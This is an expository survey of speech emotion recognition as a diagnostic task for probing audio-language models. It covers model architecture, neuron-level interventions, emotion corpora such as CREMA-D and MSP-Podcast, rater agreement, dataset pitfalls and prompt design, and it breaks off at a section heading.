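# Speech emotion recognition as a diagnostic task for audio-language models

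## Audio-language models and why emotion is used to study them

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as well as text as input and answers in text, sometimes also in speech. A user can give it a recording and ask for a transcript, a translation or a description of the speaker's tone. Speech emotion recognition is the task of assigning an emotion label, such as anger or sadness, to a recording of speech. Engineers worked on this task long before audio-language models existed, mostly because they wanted the labels. Researchers now also use it to study the models. They ask a model which emotion a recording expresses, then examine the activity inside the model to find out how it arrived at the answer.

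An emotion label describes what a voice expresses, which may have little to do with what the speaker feels. In several standard collections, the speakers are actors. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) warn against using their results to support inferences about anyone's mental state, intent or truthfulness from emotion labels.

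### One clip, from sound to answer

Suppose an actor says "It's eleven o'clock" angrily. The sentence is one of twelve in CREMA-D, a collection that covers 91 actors and six emotions (Cao, Cooper and colleagues, 2017, *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*). The words are neutral, so only the prosody (pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality) conveys the anger. In a table of vocal effects, *Time out of Mind* (2023) describes angry speech as slightly faster, louder and much higher in pitch than neutral speech, with tense articulation and abrupt pitch changes on the stressed syllables. For a model to answer "anger" based on the prosody, some information about these features has to get from the sound file to the answer, which in most audio-language models means passing through an encoder, a projector and a decoder.

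The encoder turns sound into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A two-second clip measured 16,000 times a second starts as 32,000 numbers that trace the sound wave. Software converts these into a mel-spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), on a recent model from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives typical settings of 128 bands and a 25-millisecond window, with a new window every 10 milliseconds. At these settings, the clip becomes about 200 columns of 128 numbers. A loud syllable produces high values, and a jump in pitch shifts the pattern across the bands.

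The grid then goes through the encoder's stack of layers, each of which takes in a sequence of vectors, mixes information between them, and outputs a revised sequence. Many audio-language models borrow their encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription system. Whisper's largest version has 32 encoder layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026). The encoder's output is a much shorter sequence than its input. The encoder of Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from Nvidia, produces roughly 25 vectors per second of audio according to *OmniVinci* (2025), or about 50 for this clip. Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder produces one every 160 milliseconds, or 12 to 13 for the clip. A single vector may then have to represent a whole short syllable, including its pitch movement. That movement may not survive, since OpenAI trained Whisper to produce transcripts, and the transcript of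 this sentence is the same whether the actor sounds furious or bored.

The projector then maps the encoder's vectors into the space the language model works in. It can be very simple. According to *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the projector in Qwen2-Audio, an earlier Qwen model, is a single linear map from 1,280 numbers to 4,096. Qwen2.5-Omni uses a small multi-layer network instead. The output is still a sequence of vectors, not a transcript, and it mixes together whatever the encoder kept of the words and the voice.

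The decoder is the language model that writes the answer. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) calls it the "Thinker", to distinguish it from a second component that produces speech. The decoder receives the projected audio vectors and the vectors for a written question. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the question lists five emotions, numbered 1 to 5, and the model has to answer with the number that fits the speaker. The whole sequence passes through the decoder's layers (28 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni). After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If the correct answer is anger, listed this time as option 3, and "3" gets the highest score, the model prints 3 and the researchers mark it correct.

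Different studies use the word "neuron" for different things. Each decoder layer contains a feed-forward block, which processes the vector at each position separately. The block computes two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, from that vector. It applies the fixed function SiLU(*x*) = *x* / (1 + e^(−*x*)) to each entry of *u* to get a list of gate values, *g*, then multiplies *g* and *v* entry by entry. Zhao and colleagues call each entry of *g* a neuron, and they can change its value while the model runs. Setting it to zero wipes out the matching entry of *v*, and making it larger strengthens that entry.

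### What makes a task diagnostic

Suppose the model labels the angry clip "neutral". *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) points out that benchmarks for this kind of listening score only the final answer, and that a wrong answer can have several causes. The encoder may have lost the pitch jumps and the loudness. The decoder may have received them but settled internally on the wrong emotion. Or the decoder's layers may carry "anger" clearly while the model still prints the number for "neutral". A better encoder would help in the first case but not in the last.

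A diagnostic task is one that researchers give a model to learn how it works inside, not to rank it. It can use the same question and recordings as a benchmark, but researchers collect more than the answers and use the score differently. Zhao and colleagues tested three open models on three collections of emotional speech and got accuracies between 45% and 65%, where guessing would give 20%. These scores would be unimpressive on a leaderboard, but they were high enough for the study, which mainly needed a supply of correct answers. The researchers recorded neuron activity only on clips that the model had labelled correctly, so that the activity recorded for "anger" would come from runs in which the model did answer "anger". The limitation is that they selected neurons using only the model's activity when it succeeded.

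Researchers trying to explain why a model's internal activity differs between two clips want the clips to differ in as little as possible, so control matters more to them than difficulty or variety. A benchmark, by contrast, can mix clips that differ in speaker, words, microphone and mood, as long as the labels are sound. The researchers also need access to the model's internals, so this work uses models with downloadable weights.

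### Why emotion

Emotion is useful for studying audio-language models mainly because people can say the same words with different emotions. If a model gives different answers to an angry and a neutral "It's eleven o'clock" from the same actor, the words can't be the reason. Psychologists wanted such recordings long before audio-language models existed. Busso, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2017), in *MSP-IMPROV*, note that studies of emotion perception often need fixed wording that conveys different emotions. In the RAVDESS collection, 24 actors speak the same two sentences in eight emotional tones. *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* reports that the sentences were matched for length, word frequency and familiarity.

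Words also convey emotion, so researchers can test whether a model relies more on the words or the voice. When a speaker delivers good news in a miserable voice, the model's answer indicates which of the two influenced it more. Researchers can also remove one of them. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) compares answers from the transcript alone, the audio alone and both together. Few other properties of speech are conveyed by both words and voice in a way that lets researchers separate the two.

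The other reasons are practical. Labelled collections already exist, so researchers can avoid the expense of labelling emotion themselves. For CREMA-D alone, Cao and colleagues recruited 2,443 people to rate the clips. The set of answers is also small. With five options, the researcher knows the chance level, can shuffle the numbering so that a bias toward "1" doesn't favour one emotion, and can compare the model's internal scores for each option.

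Free descriptions are much harder to score. Koduru and colleagues asked models to describe the tone of a recording briefly in their own words, then sorted the replies with a keyword list. When Qwen2.5-Omni described a sad reading of a weather forecast as "sleepy", the reply counted as a miss, although low energy and slow speech are features of a sad voice.

Audio-language models can also be tested on whether they distinguish questions from statements by intonation. "It's eleven o'clock" can be either, depending on its pitch contour, so the task tests whether a model picks up intonation that serves a grammatical function. Peng and Nuchged tested both this distinction and emotion, and judged the question/statement distinction less readable inside the models. Its labels are cleaner, though, because listeners disagree far more about emotions than about whether someone asked a question.

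Speaker identity would instead test the features of a voice that stay the same when the speaker's mood changes, so an angry and a neutral clip from the same actor should get the same answer. It is also awkward to ask a language model who is speaking, because it has no name for a stranger's voice. Evaluations of speech encoders have treated the two tasks separately. *Refining Self-Supervised Learnt Speech Representation using Brain Activations* (2024), for example, lists speaker identification under speaker tasks and emotion under paralinguistics, the study of how things are said.

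### From speech encoders to neurons

The approach grew out of work on encoders that had no language model attached. *SUPERB* (2021), a benchmark for such encoders, is already partly diagnostic. The tester freezes the encoder's parameters and trains a small classifier on its output for each task. For emotion, the classifier labels speech from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, as neutral, happy, sad or angry. Because the encoder is frozen and the classifier is small, a good score suggests that the information was already in the encoder's vectors. *S-JEPA* (2026) still uses this test and reports 64.83% for a new small encoder.

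SUPERB's classifiers take a learned weighted average of the encoder's layers as input. Some papers, including *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions* (2024), treat the weights as a hint about which layers hold the useful information. Testing each layer separately is more direct. Shah, Singla and colleagues did this with two encoders, wav2vec 2.0 and Mockingjay, in *What all do audio transformer models hear?* (2021). They averaged each layer's vectors over time and trained a small network to predict 46 properties of the recording from the result. These included features of the delivery, such as mean pitch, pauses, stress, and the cycle-to-cycle irregularity of the voice, and features of the text, such as the number of adjectives. Basic acoustic properties were easiest to recover from the first two layers of wav2vec 2.0, but from the last layer of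 Mockingjay. Encoders therefore don't all represent sound in early layers and meaning in late ones, so each model has to be measured separately. None of the 46 properties was an emotion, although several help make a voice sound angry.

Koduru and colleagues rightly point out that these studies examine only the encoder. They don't follow the information into the projector and decoder, so they can't explain why a complete audio-language model seems insensitive to tone of voice. Meanwhile, other researchers had been identifying individual neurons in text-only models, including neurons tied to particular languages, and switching them off to see which abilities the models lost. Zhao and colleagues combined the two lines of research, and they explicitly describe speech emotion recognition as a diagnostic task. They record the activity of the decoder's neurons while the model answers correctly,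 identify the neurons whose activity depends on the emotion, and intervene on those to see whether the answers change. By August 2026, *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) had extended the idea across languages.

The evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Koduru, Peng, Zhao and their co-authors all study Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which dates from March 2025. Its successor, Qwen3.5-Omni, is far larger and uses a mixture-of-experts design, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network. Peng and Nuchged say that this kind of design breaks an assumption behind their methods, and they leave open whether their findings apply to such models.

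### Four claims and the evidence they need

"The model recognises anger" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most modest claim is that the model answers correctly. This requires accuracy clearly above chance, with equal numbers of clips per emotion, on recordings that weren't in the model's training data. That last condition is hard to meet because developers train on the same public collections that researchers test on. Peng and Nuchged had to leave out the CREMA-D results for one of their four models for this reason. Even when the model answers correctly, it may have relied on the words alone, unless the wording is the same for every emotion.

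A second claim is that the emotion can be read from the model's layers. The evidence is a simple classifier that predicts the emotion from the model's internal activity, on speakers absent from the classifier's training data, and does better than it would on an untrained network. A model can pass this test and still answer badly. Koduru and colleagues used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad and whispered. Their classifiers identified the style from the late encoder layers 82% to 85% of the time, but the models' own descriptions were right for only 20% to 54% of the recordings, with chance at 14%. Some of that gap must come from scoring free descriptions with a keyword list, but hardly all of it, since Qwen2-Audio got only 1% of the whispered clips right. A classifier's success shows only that the information is available to the classifier, and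 the model may not use it.

To show that the activity affects the answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Peng and Nuchged computed the average difference between the decoder's internal states for angry and neutral clips, then added a multiple of it at one late layer while Qwen2.5-Omni processed other CREMA-D clips. The model recognised 37% of the angry clips as angry without the addition, and 100% when the multiple was large enough. This is strong evidence that the activity can change the answer, but weaker evidence that the model relies on it without intervention. A large enough multiple also made the model label some neutral clips as angry.

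The strongest claim is that particular units are selective, so that the units for anger affect recognition of anger and leave sadness and the other emotions mostly alone. To test this, a researcher has to remove those units, measure the effect on the other emotions as well as on anger, and compare it with the effect of removing the same number of neurons at random, because damaging almost any important part of a network will lower accuracy on angry clips. In Zhao and colleagues' results for Audio Flamingo 3, switching off the neurons most often active for an emotion lowered accuracy by about 35 points both on that emotion and on the others. Switching off neurons chosen for the contrast between emotions lowered accuracy by about 15 points on their own emotion and, on average, by almost nothing on the others.

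## Choosing labels and recordings, and what each can show

All four claims compare something in the model with an emotion label, so it matters who supplied the label and how. For the angry reading of "It's eleven o'clock", the label "anger" could mean the emotion the actor was told to express, the emotion listeners perceived, or the emotion the actor reported feeling at the time.

### Intended, perceived and felt emotion

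CREMA-D labels both the intended emotion, which the actor was asked to express, and the perceived emotion, which raters chose later. The two often differ. Raters who had only the sound chose the intended emotion 40.9% of the time, according to *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*. Guessing among the six emotions would give about 17%. Raters chose the intended emotion more often with the video alone (58.2%) and with sound and video together (63.6%).

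"Accuracy on CREMA-D" is ambiguous because some researchers score a model against the emotion the actor was told to express and others against the emotion the raters chose. A score of 60% against the actor's instructions, with all six emotions as options, is far above what the raters achieved from audio alone, even though it looks mediocre.

Trained classifiers can do better still. Peng and Nuchged trained simple classifiers on the vectors that enter the decoder of models with Whisper-style encoders. The classifiers labelled 79% to 92% of clips correctly on CREMA-D and ESD, another acted collection. The comparison with human raters is loose, because the classifiers chose among four emotions instead of six, but the gap is wide. Part of it is probably due to practice, since the classifiers trained on labelled clips from the same collection, while a rater hears strangers and gets no feedback.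 A classifier can learn how one group of actors performed anger in one studio, which is a narrower skill than recognising anger in general.

Labels for felt emotion are the hardest to collect. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) describes MuSE, a corpus of 28 University of Michigan students, each recorded in one session during final exams and one after. The students watched short videos, answered emotionally evocative questions, and reported their own emotion and stress. Crowd workers then rated the recordings, so a researcher can compare the two sets of labels. The students' reports still depend on how well they could describe their feelings and what they were willing to tell a researcher. Research on audio-language models mostly uses labels from instructions or raters.

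### Categories and ratings

A rater can assign a clip a category, such as anger, or score it on scales, usually valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong). Happy speech typically scores high on valence and arousal, and sad speech low on both. Anger and fear are both negative and active, but dominance helps separate them.

*The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of podcast speech labeled with both systems. Each rater picks one primary emotion from anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt and neutral, or picks "other" and types a word. Raters also tick every emotion they perceive in the clip from a list of 16, and rate valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7, using cartoon figures as a guide.

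Valence and arousal scales record differences between clips that share an emotion label. Zhou, Sisman and colleagues (2021), in *Emotional voice conversion*, give the example of full-blown "hot" anger and milder "cold" anger. Both are labelled "anger", but a model that recognises anger only when it is shouted will miss much of the cold anger. In MSP-Podcast, clips with the same primary emotion vary widely in their valence and arousal ratings.

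But scales don't remove disagreement. Researchers usually average the ratings, so a clip that half the raters score 2 and half score 6 gets the same 4 as a clip that all of them score 4. Busso and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and found 0.51 for valence, 0.44 for arousal and 0.39 for dominance. Most diagnostic studies use categories because audio-language models answer in words.

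Either way, one label has to cover the whole clip. A speaker's emotion can change within a turn, which is one reason Busso and colleagues kept clips under 11 seconds. They also dropped clips under 2.75 seconds because raters need some context. In the MSP-Conversation corpus (Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues, 2026), raters instead adjusted their ratings continuously through more than 70 hours of conversation. Those recordings would suit a study of how a model tracks a change of mood, which clips with one label each can't support.

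### Votes and disagreement

Suppose that 60% of all listeners would call a clip angry and 40% would call it sad. A system that must give one answer does best by answering "angry", and a randomly chosen listener will agree with it 60% of the time. A better encoder can't raise that figure, because the listeners themselves disagree. Answering at random in the same proportions would give 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% agreement, which is also how often two randomly chosen listeners would agree with each other.

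The limit changes when researchers score against a majority vote. A panel of five raters would label the clip angry about 68% of the time and sad the rest of the time. Over a large set of such clips, a system that always gave the more popular answer would therefore score about 68%. With 25 raters per clip, it would score about 85%. Adding raters makes the label more stable but doesn't make the clip less ambiguous.

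Real clips vary, and many of them are much clearer than this one. Fleiss' kappa summarises agreement over a whole collection. It takes the observed rate at which raters agree, subtracts the rate expected by chance, and divides by the largest value that difference could have:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the primary emotions in MSP-Podcast, kappa is 0.41. *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) reports 0.43 for dialogue from the sitcom *Friends* and cites 0.4 for IEMOCAP. If chance agreement were 25%, a kappa of 0.41 would mean that two raters chose the same label for about 56% of clips. Busso and colleagues call 0.41 high for natural speech with eight categories. That's fair by the standards of the field, but a single label per clip still hides a lot of disagreement.

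Agreement also depends on how researchers manage the raters. Busso and colleagues began with crowd workers. Around September 2021, they noticed batches with the same answer for every clip, apparently from bots, and eventually removed 430 workers and nearly 45,000 annotations. They switched to student raters, who received weekly reports on how well they agreed with each other. Students with low agreement had to retrain on clips where their answers differed from the others', and then saw what the others had chosen. This surely reduced carelessness, but it may also have raised agreement by teaching students with unusual but honest perceptions to answer like the majority.

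The voting rule determines which clips get an emotion label. MSP-Podcast uses a plurality, so an emotion can win with two votes out of five if the other three are all different. In MELD, three people labelled each utterance, and Poria and colleagues removed the 89 utterances on which all three differed. One was "Or, call an ambulance", which was labelled anger, surprise and neutral. In the final release of MSP-Podcast, 48,180 of the 267,905 clips (18%) have no winning emotion, and researchers usually leave these out. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes* (2026) studies valence, arousal and dominance, which are rated for every clip, but still uses only clips whose raters agreed on one of the eight categories. A model's accuracy on the remaining clips will be higher than on ordinary speech, because the hardest clips are missing.

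A soft label records the share of listeners who chose each emotion. The example above would be labeled 60% anger and 40% sadness, and a system would score best by predicting those probabilities. Busso and colleagues released every individual annotation, so anyone can compute soft labels for the public parts of MSP-Podcast. Soft labels would be useful for diagnostic work because a model's internal scores for anger and sadness may be close on a clip that also divides listeners. In that case the model may be tracking a real ambiguity, which a single "correct" label would make look like a weakness.

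### The unclear status of "neutral"

"Neutral" is the most common label in natural speech and probably the least well defined. An actor may take it as an instruction to express no particular emotion. A rater may choose it when the speaker is calm, when the emotion is too faint to name, or when no other label fits. RAVDESS has separate labels for "calm" and "neutral", while most collections merge them.

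Busso and colleagues used classifiers to find emotional speech for most of their clips. For one test set, they skipped this step and had raters label every usable clip from 117 podcasts. Neutral speech made up 45.8% of that set, compared with just under 30% of the whole collection, and agreement between raters fell to a kappa of 0.29. They attribute the drop to neutral speech, which tends to be more uncertain.

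In MELD, 47% of the utterances are labeled neutral. A model that always answered "neutral" would get nearly half of them right, so 50% accuracy would mean very little. MELD's predecessor, EmotionLines, which covered the same dialogue in text only, also had a "non-neutral" label for 2,772 utterances that raters agreed expressed some emotion but disagreed on which one.

A model's answer of "neutral" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean that the model detected a flat delivery, or that it found nothing emotional in the words and ignored the voice. Loudness is also a confound in a diagnostic study that contrasts anger with neutral, because the angry clips will mostly be louder. Whatever the study finds inside the model might respond to loud speech in general. Comparing anger with happiness would better test whether it does.

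### Whether a voice reveals what the speaker feels

Psychologists disagree about how closely vocal expression follows felt emotion. Evidence for a close and partly universal link comes largely from studies in which listeners judge speakers from other cultures. Juslin and Laukka (2003), in *Communication of emotions in vocal expression and music performance*, reviewed 104 studies and found that listeners identified a handful of basic emotions well above chance, and only somewhat less accurately when the speaker came from another culture. The emotions also had fairly consistent acoustic patterns. Peng and Nuchged cite this review for the cues that separate their emotional clips.

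In *Emotion inferences from vocal expression correlate across languages and cultures*, Scherer, Banse and Wallbott (2001) played German actors' readings of meaningless sentences to listeners in nine countries. The listeners chose the intended emotion from five options 66% of the time on average, ranging from 74% in Germany to 52% in Indonesia. Listeners in every country made similar errors, which is hard to explain if each culture has its own arbitrary code for vocal emotion. But accuracy fell as the listeners' language became less similar to German, so culture plays some part.

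Constructionists, of whom Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best known, hold that people build an emotion such as anger out of more basic feelings, learned concepts and the situation, so they expect no fixed vocal signature for it. They object to giving listeners a list of emotions to choose from, because someone who hears a loud, unpleasant voice can pick "anger" without perceiving anger as such if it is the only option that fits. For *Cultural relativity in perceiving emotion from vocalizations* (2014), Gendron, Roberson and colleagues played Western emotional vocalisations to Himba people in Namibia and asked for free descriptions instead. The participants mostly didn't give the expected emotion words, but their answers did reflect valence and, to a lesser extent, arousal. An earlier study by Sauter and colleagues had found that Himba listeners recognised basic emotions from such sounds, but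 those listeners heard a short story about an emotion and chose which of two sounds matched it. The choice of task therefore seems to matter a great deal.

Barrett and others have also argued, mainly from research on faces, that people express the same emotion in different ways in different situations, and that the same expression can accompany different emotions. If this holds for voices, even perfect agreement among listeners wouldn't establish what a speaker felt.

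The experiments with actors can't settle that last point, whichever side is right about culture. Scherer's 66% is how often listeners identified the emotion an actor was told to portray, which the actor may not have felt. Scherer distinguishes "push" effects, where bodily arousal changes the voice, from "pull" effects, where speakers shape their voices to suit a social situation, and an actor can produce the second without the first. There is good evidence that listeners can recover some emotional information from the voice across cultures, and it is stronger for valence and arousal than for specific emotion categories. That is enough for a diagnostic study that claims only that a model recovers the intended or perceived emotion.

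### What the main collections contain

Collections with fixed sentences give the researcher the most control. CREMA-D, one of these, has 7,442 clips. Cao and colleagues asked for four emotion levels (low, medium, high and unspecified), so some clips express emotion only faintly on purpose, which may help explain the raters' low accuracy. According to *Deep Learning Techniques for Speech Emotion Recognition, from Databases to Models*, the raters gave 223,260 ratings, which is 30 per clip, or about ten each for sound, video and both together. CREMA-D's great strength is its number of speakers, but it has only 12 sentences, so it can't show whether a result holds for other wordings.

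VESUS has the opposite balance, with ten actors reading more than 250 short phrases, chosen for their neutral meanings, in five emotional states. Peng and Nuchged used about 10,000 of the clips, and their classifiers got 69% to 72% right on VESUS, well below their scores on CREMA-D and ESD. Testing a method on VESUS is a good way to check whether its results on CREMA-D depend on that dataset's actors or sentences.

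ESD contains about 29 hours of studio recordings, in which ten English speakers and ten Mandarin speakers each say 350 sentences in five emotions. Zhou and colleagues built it to train systems that change the emotion of a recorded voice, so they wanted clean sound and the same sentence in every emotion. The clean sound is a drawback for recognition, since a model that does well on studio recordings may fail on a telephone call. Peng and Nuchged used the English half as supporting evidence and say it controls differences other than emotion less tightly than their main collections do.

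Expresso is a collection of speech in different styles, which only partly overlap with emotions. *DC-Spin* (2024) reports 26 styles. *Seamless* (2023), a paper on speech translation, describes eight styles of read speech plus improvised dialogues, and its list includes happy, sad, confused, enunciated and whispered. Whispering is easy to identify acoustically and has no fixed emotional meaning, so a model that can't report it has a problem with voices that isn't limited to emotion.

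IEMOCAP and MELD contain acted dialogue. For IEMOCAP, ten actors performed scripted and improvised scenes in pairs. *Representation learning through cross-modal conditional teacher-student training for speech emotion recognition* (2021) reports 12 hours of speech and 10,039 utterances. At least three people labelled each utterance, with both categories and scales. The dialogue is closer to conversation than a repeated sentence is, but the words vary with the emotion, and IEMOCAP has only ten speakers.

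MELD has about 13,700 utterances from 1,433 *Friends* dialogues, and 42% of the utterances have fewer than five words. The labellers watched the video, which can make a label unfair to a model that gets only the sound. Raters working from the transcript labelled "This guy fell asleep!" as "non-neutral", but Poria and colleagues' raters, who saw an angry face and heard a high-pitched voice, labelled it "anger". The voice helps with this line, but for others the deciding evidence may be a facial expression or an event earlier in the scene. If a model gets such a line wrong from the isolated clip, the error is weak evidence of how well it recognises emotion from sound.

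MSP-Podcast is the natural collection, with 409 hours of speech from more than 3,600 speakers and at least five raters per clip. It is natural in that nobody asked the speakers to perform an emotion, although people do perform on podcasts. Some of the classifiers used to select the clips had been trained on CREMA-D and IEMOCAP, so speech that resembles acted emotion was more likely to be selected. Busso and colleagues tried to limit this bias by using over 48 selection criteria. Some emotions are still rare, with only 1,943 clips labelled "fear".

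| Corpus | Speech | What the label records | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91 actors, 12 sentences | Instruction to the actor, and raters' choices | Does the answer change with the voice when the words stay the same? |
| VESUS | 10 actors, over 250 phrases | Instruction to the actor, and crowd ratings | Does the same result hold across many wordings? |
| ESD | 20 speakers, 350 sentences each, English or Mandarin | Instruction to the speaker | Does it hold in clean recordings of two languages? |
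| Expresso | Read sentences and improvised dialogue | Instruction about style | Can the model distinguish ways of speaking that aren't emotions? |
| IEMOCAP | 10 actors in paired scenes | Perceived emotion, as categories and scales | Does the model agree with raters when words and voice both vary? |
| MELD | *Friends* dialogue | Emotion perceived by people who watched the video | Does it agree with viewers about short lines from a conversation? |
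| MSP-Podcast | Over 3,600 podcast speakers | Perceived emotion, as categories and scales | Does a finding from acted speech carry over to unscripted speech? |

A study of how a model uses prosody would do well to start with CREMA-D or VESUS and then move to MSP-Podcast. Starting with dialogue makes it hard to tell whether the model's answer came from the words or the voice. Zhao and colleagues used only IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast, so the neurons they identified could respond partly to emotional words. Their finding that the neurons affect one emotion more than others still holds, but it doesn't show that the neurons respond to the voice.

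### Faults that can mislead a study

The most familiar fault is wording that gives away the label. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) measured this by giving language models only the transcripts. A GPT model identified the label for 82% of the clips in eNTERFACE'05, an acted collection in which each sentence was written to express a particular emotion. It scored 60% on MELD, which is less impressive than it looks because neutral is so common there, and 54% on CMU-MOSEI, a collection of online opinion videos. In a second test, a simple classifier using numerical summaries of the sentences was perfect on eNTERFACE'05, where the same sentences recur, and poor on the other two.

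Papers on emotional speech, including the one by Zhou and colleagues, often repeat a 1960s claim that words convey only 7% of a message about feelings. That number came from experiments with isolated words, so it doesn't justify ignoring transcripts. When a model scores about as well from text alone as from audio, those scores alone can't show whether it used the voice. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, for example, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 36.4% from the text and 36.6% from the audio on recordings whose words broadly match the emotion. Fixed sentences remove this problem, as do synthetic recordings whose words and voice conflict, although synthetic voices introduce other problems.

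Speaker and recording cues are harder to notice. If most of the sad clips in a podcast collection come from one series about bereavement, a classifier could label them correctly by recognising the host's voice or the microphone. In CREMA-D the actors all perform the same range of emotions, so identity alone doesn't reveal the label. But a classifier can still learn how a particular actor sounds when angry, and will then do well on that actor's other angry clips. To prevent this, all of an actor's clips should go in either the training set or the test set. *Hybrid CNN-embedding fusion with MFCC-SVM for speech emotion recognition* tests its models on CREMA-D with both a random split and a split by actor. A much lower score on the split by actor would indicate that a model had relied on learning how particular actors sound.

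Questioning a finished audio-language model involves no training, but the same problem arises when a researcher trains a classifier on the model's layers, or selects neurons on some clips and tests them on others. Even MSP-Podcast needs care, because two of its test sets share speakers, and some speakers in the training set are unidentified, so a few may also appear in the test sets. To check for recording cues, a researcher can remove the speech and test whether a classifier can still predict the emotion from the background noise. In a sitcom, audience laughter is an obvious cue of this kind because it can mark a line as a joke.

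Category mismatch arises when two collections use different sets of emotions, or the same word for different things. For example, CREMA-D has disgust and fear but no surprise, while ESD has surprise but neither of the other two. Peng and Nuchged kept only happiness, sadness, anger and neutral, which are in CREMA-D, VESUS and ESD. Zhao and colleagues also kept only the emotions that their three collections share.

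Two datasets can use the same label differently, because raters' choices depend on which other labels are available. IEMOCAP offers "frustration" as a category. MSP-Podcast raters had to choose a different primary emotion for a frustrated speaker, perhaps anger, and could add frustration only as a secondary emotion. It was among the most popular secondary choices, so "anger" probably covers more ground in MSP-Podcast than in IEMOCAP. A result that transfers well for some emotions and badly for others is a sign of such a mismatch. Zhao and colleagues found this unevenness when they selected neurons on one dataset and tested them on another. Different labels could explain some of it, but so could different microphones and speaking styles, and their experiment doesn't separate these causes.

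The last fault is training contamination, where developers have already trained the model on the test recordings or on others from the same collection. Because of it, Peng and Nuchged could not use the CREMA-D or ESD results for DeSTA2.5-Audio, or a smaller collection, JL-Corpus, for Audio Flamingo 3. They could use VESUS for all four models, which is a large part of its value to them.

Training on a collection's official training portion is ordinary practice and doesn't invalidate the test, but it changes what a good score means, because the model has learned how these actors or raters use the word "anger" and may do much worse on other recordings. The layers of a model trained on CREMA-D labels may also separate that collection's emotions neatly, which a researcher could mistake for something models learn from speech in general.

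A new benchmark may still test models on recordings they were trained on. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) pairs new questions with recordings from older collections, including CREMA-D, ESD, IEMOCAP and MELD. MELD's dialogue comes from *Friends*, and a language model has probably also seen many of the show's scripts in training, because they are all over the web.

If a developer provides a list of training data, that is the easiest place to spot contamination. Otherwise, a researcher can compare the model's accuracy on a public collection with its accuracy on new recordings of the same kind, and treat a large gap as a warning. Busso and colleagues made such checks easier by withholding the labels of one MSP-Podcast test set, which has 400 clips for each of eight emotions. Researchers submit their predictions to a website that scores them. This set is better suited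 to testing a model's answers than to studying its neurons, because a neuron study needs the label of each clip.

Contamination would affect some results of the neuron experiments more than others. Peng and Nuchged note that Audio Flamingo 3 was trained on widely used emotion collections, and Zhao and colleagues tested it on three of the most widely used. If the training and test recordings overlapped, the model's accuracy before any intervention would be hard to interpret. The change after an intervention would still be informative, because both sets of answers came from the same model with the same training. But it would be unclear whether the neurons respond to anger in speech or to anger as those collections present it.

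## Giving the test and scoring the answers

Small choices in how researchers prompt the model and score its reply can matter as much as the choice of model. Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *VoxEmo*, tried five versions of the same prompt on 35 collections of emotional speech. On TESS, a collection of acted English, Qwen2-Audio scored 49 points higher with the best version than with the worst. On CREMA-D, its score fell from 66 to 20 when the prompt asked for a transcript before the label.

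### The multiple-choice prompt

Zhao and colleagues have the model reply with the number of an emotion instead of its name, so they don't have to decide whether "annoyed" counts as "angry". Numbered replies also help them look for neurons that respond to emotion in a voice. If the model had to print "anger", they could mistake neurons that help produce that word for neurons that respond to an angry voice.

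They also reshuffle the numbering for every clip, so that a model's habit of picking option 1 doesn't favour any emotion. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, instead wrote four versions of the prompt, so that each emotion appeared once in every position. Models tuned for emotion recognition need this precaution too. *UEmo-D1* (2026) reports that such models lost accuracy when only the order of the options rotated.

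Shuffling the options spreads a position bias evenly over the emotions, but the bias still causes wrong answers. Shuffling also doesn't help with a preference for a word such as "neutral", which persists wherever the word appears in the list. Peng and Nuchged corrected for both biases. They averaged the probability that the model gave each option across all the clips, then lowered the scores of the options it favoured and raised the others. The correction needs no labels, but it assumes that the emotions are about equally common. Accuracy rose by between 1 and 14 points for all five of their models on both CREMA-D and VESUS. Qwen2.5-Omni gained the most, going from 53% to 67% on CREMA-D, so many of its errors there came from biases towards particular answers.

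Using the same number of clips for each emotion stops a model from scoring well just by favouring a common label. Zhao and colleagues test on 200 clips per emotion from IEMOCAP and MELD, and 500 from MSP-Podcast. Equal numbers also make the results for each emotion equally precise, but with 200 clips, an accuracy near 50% still has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

The last setting is the decoding method. A language model often picks its next word at random, favoring more likely words, so two runs on the same clip can produce different answers. With greedy decoding, it always picks the word with the highest score. This matters most when researchers switch off neurons and compare the answers before and after, because with random picking some answers would change by chance. But greedy decoding doesn't show how close the scores were, so a model that scores anger just above sadness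 gives the same answer as one that scores anger much higher.

### Turning replies into labels

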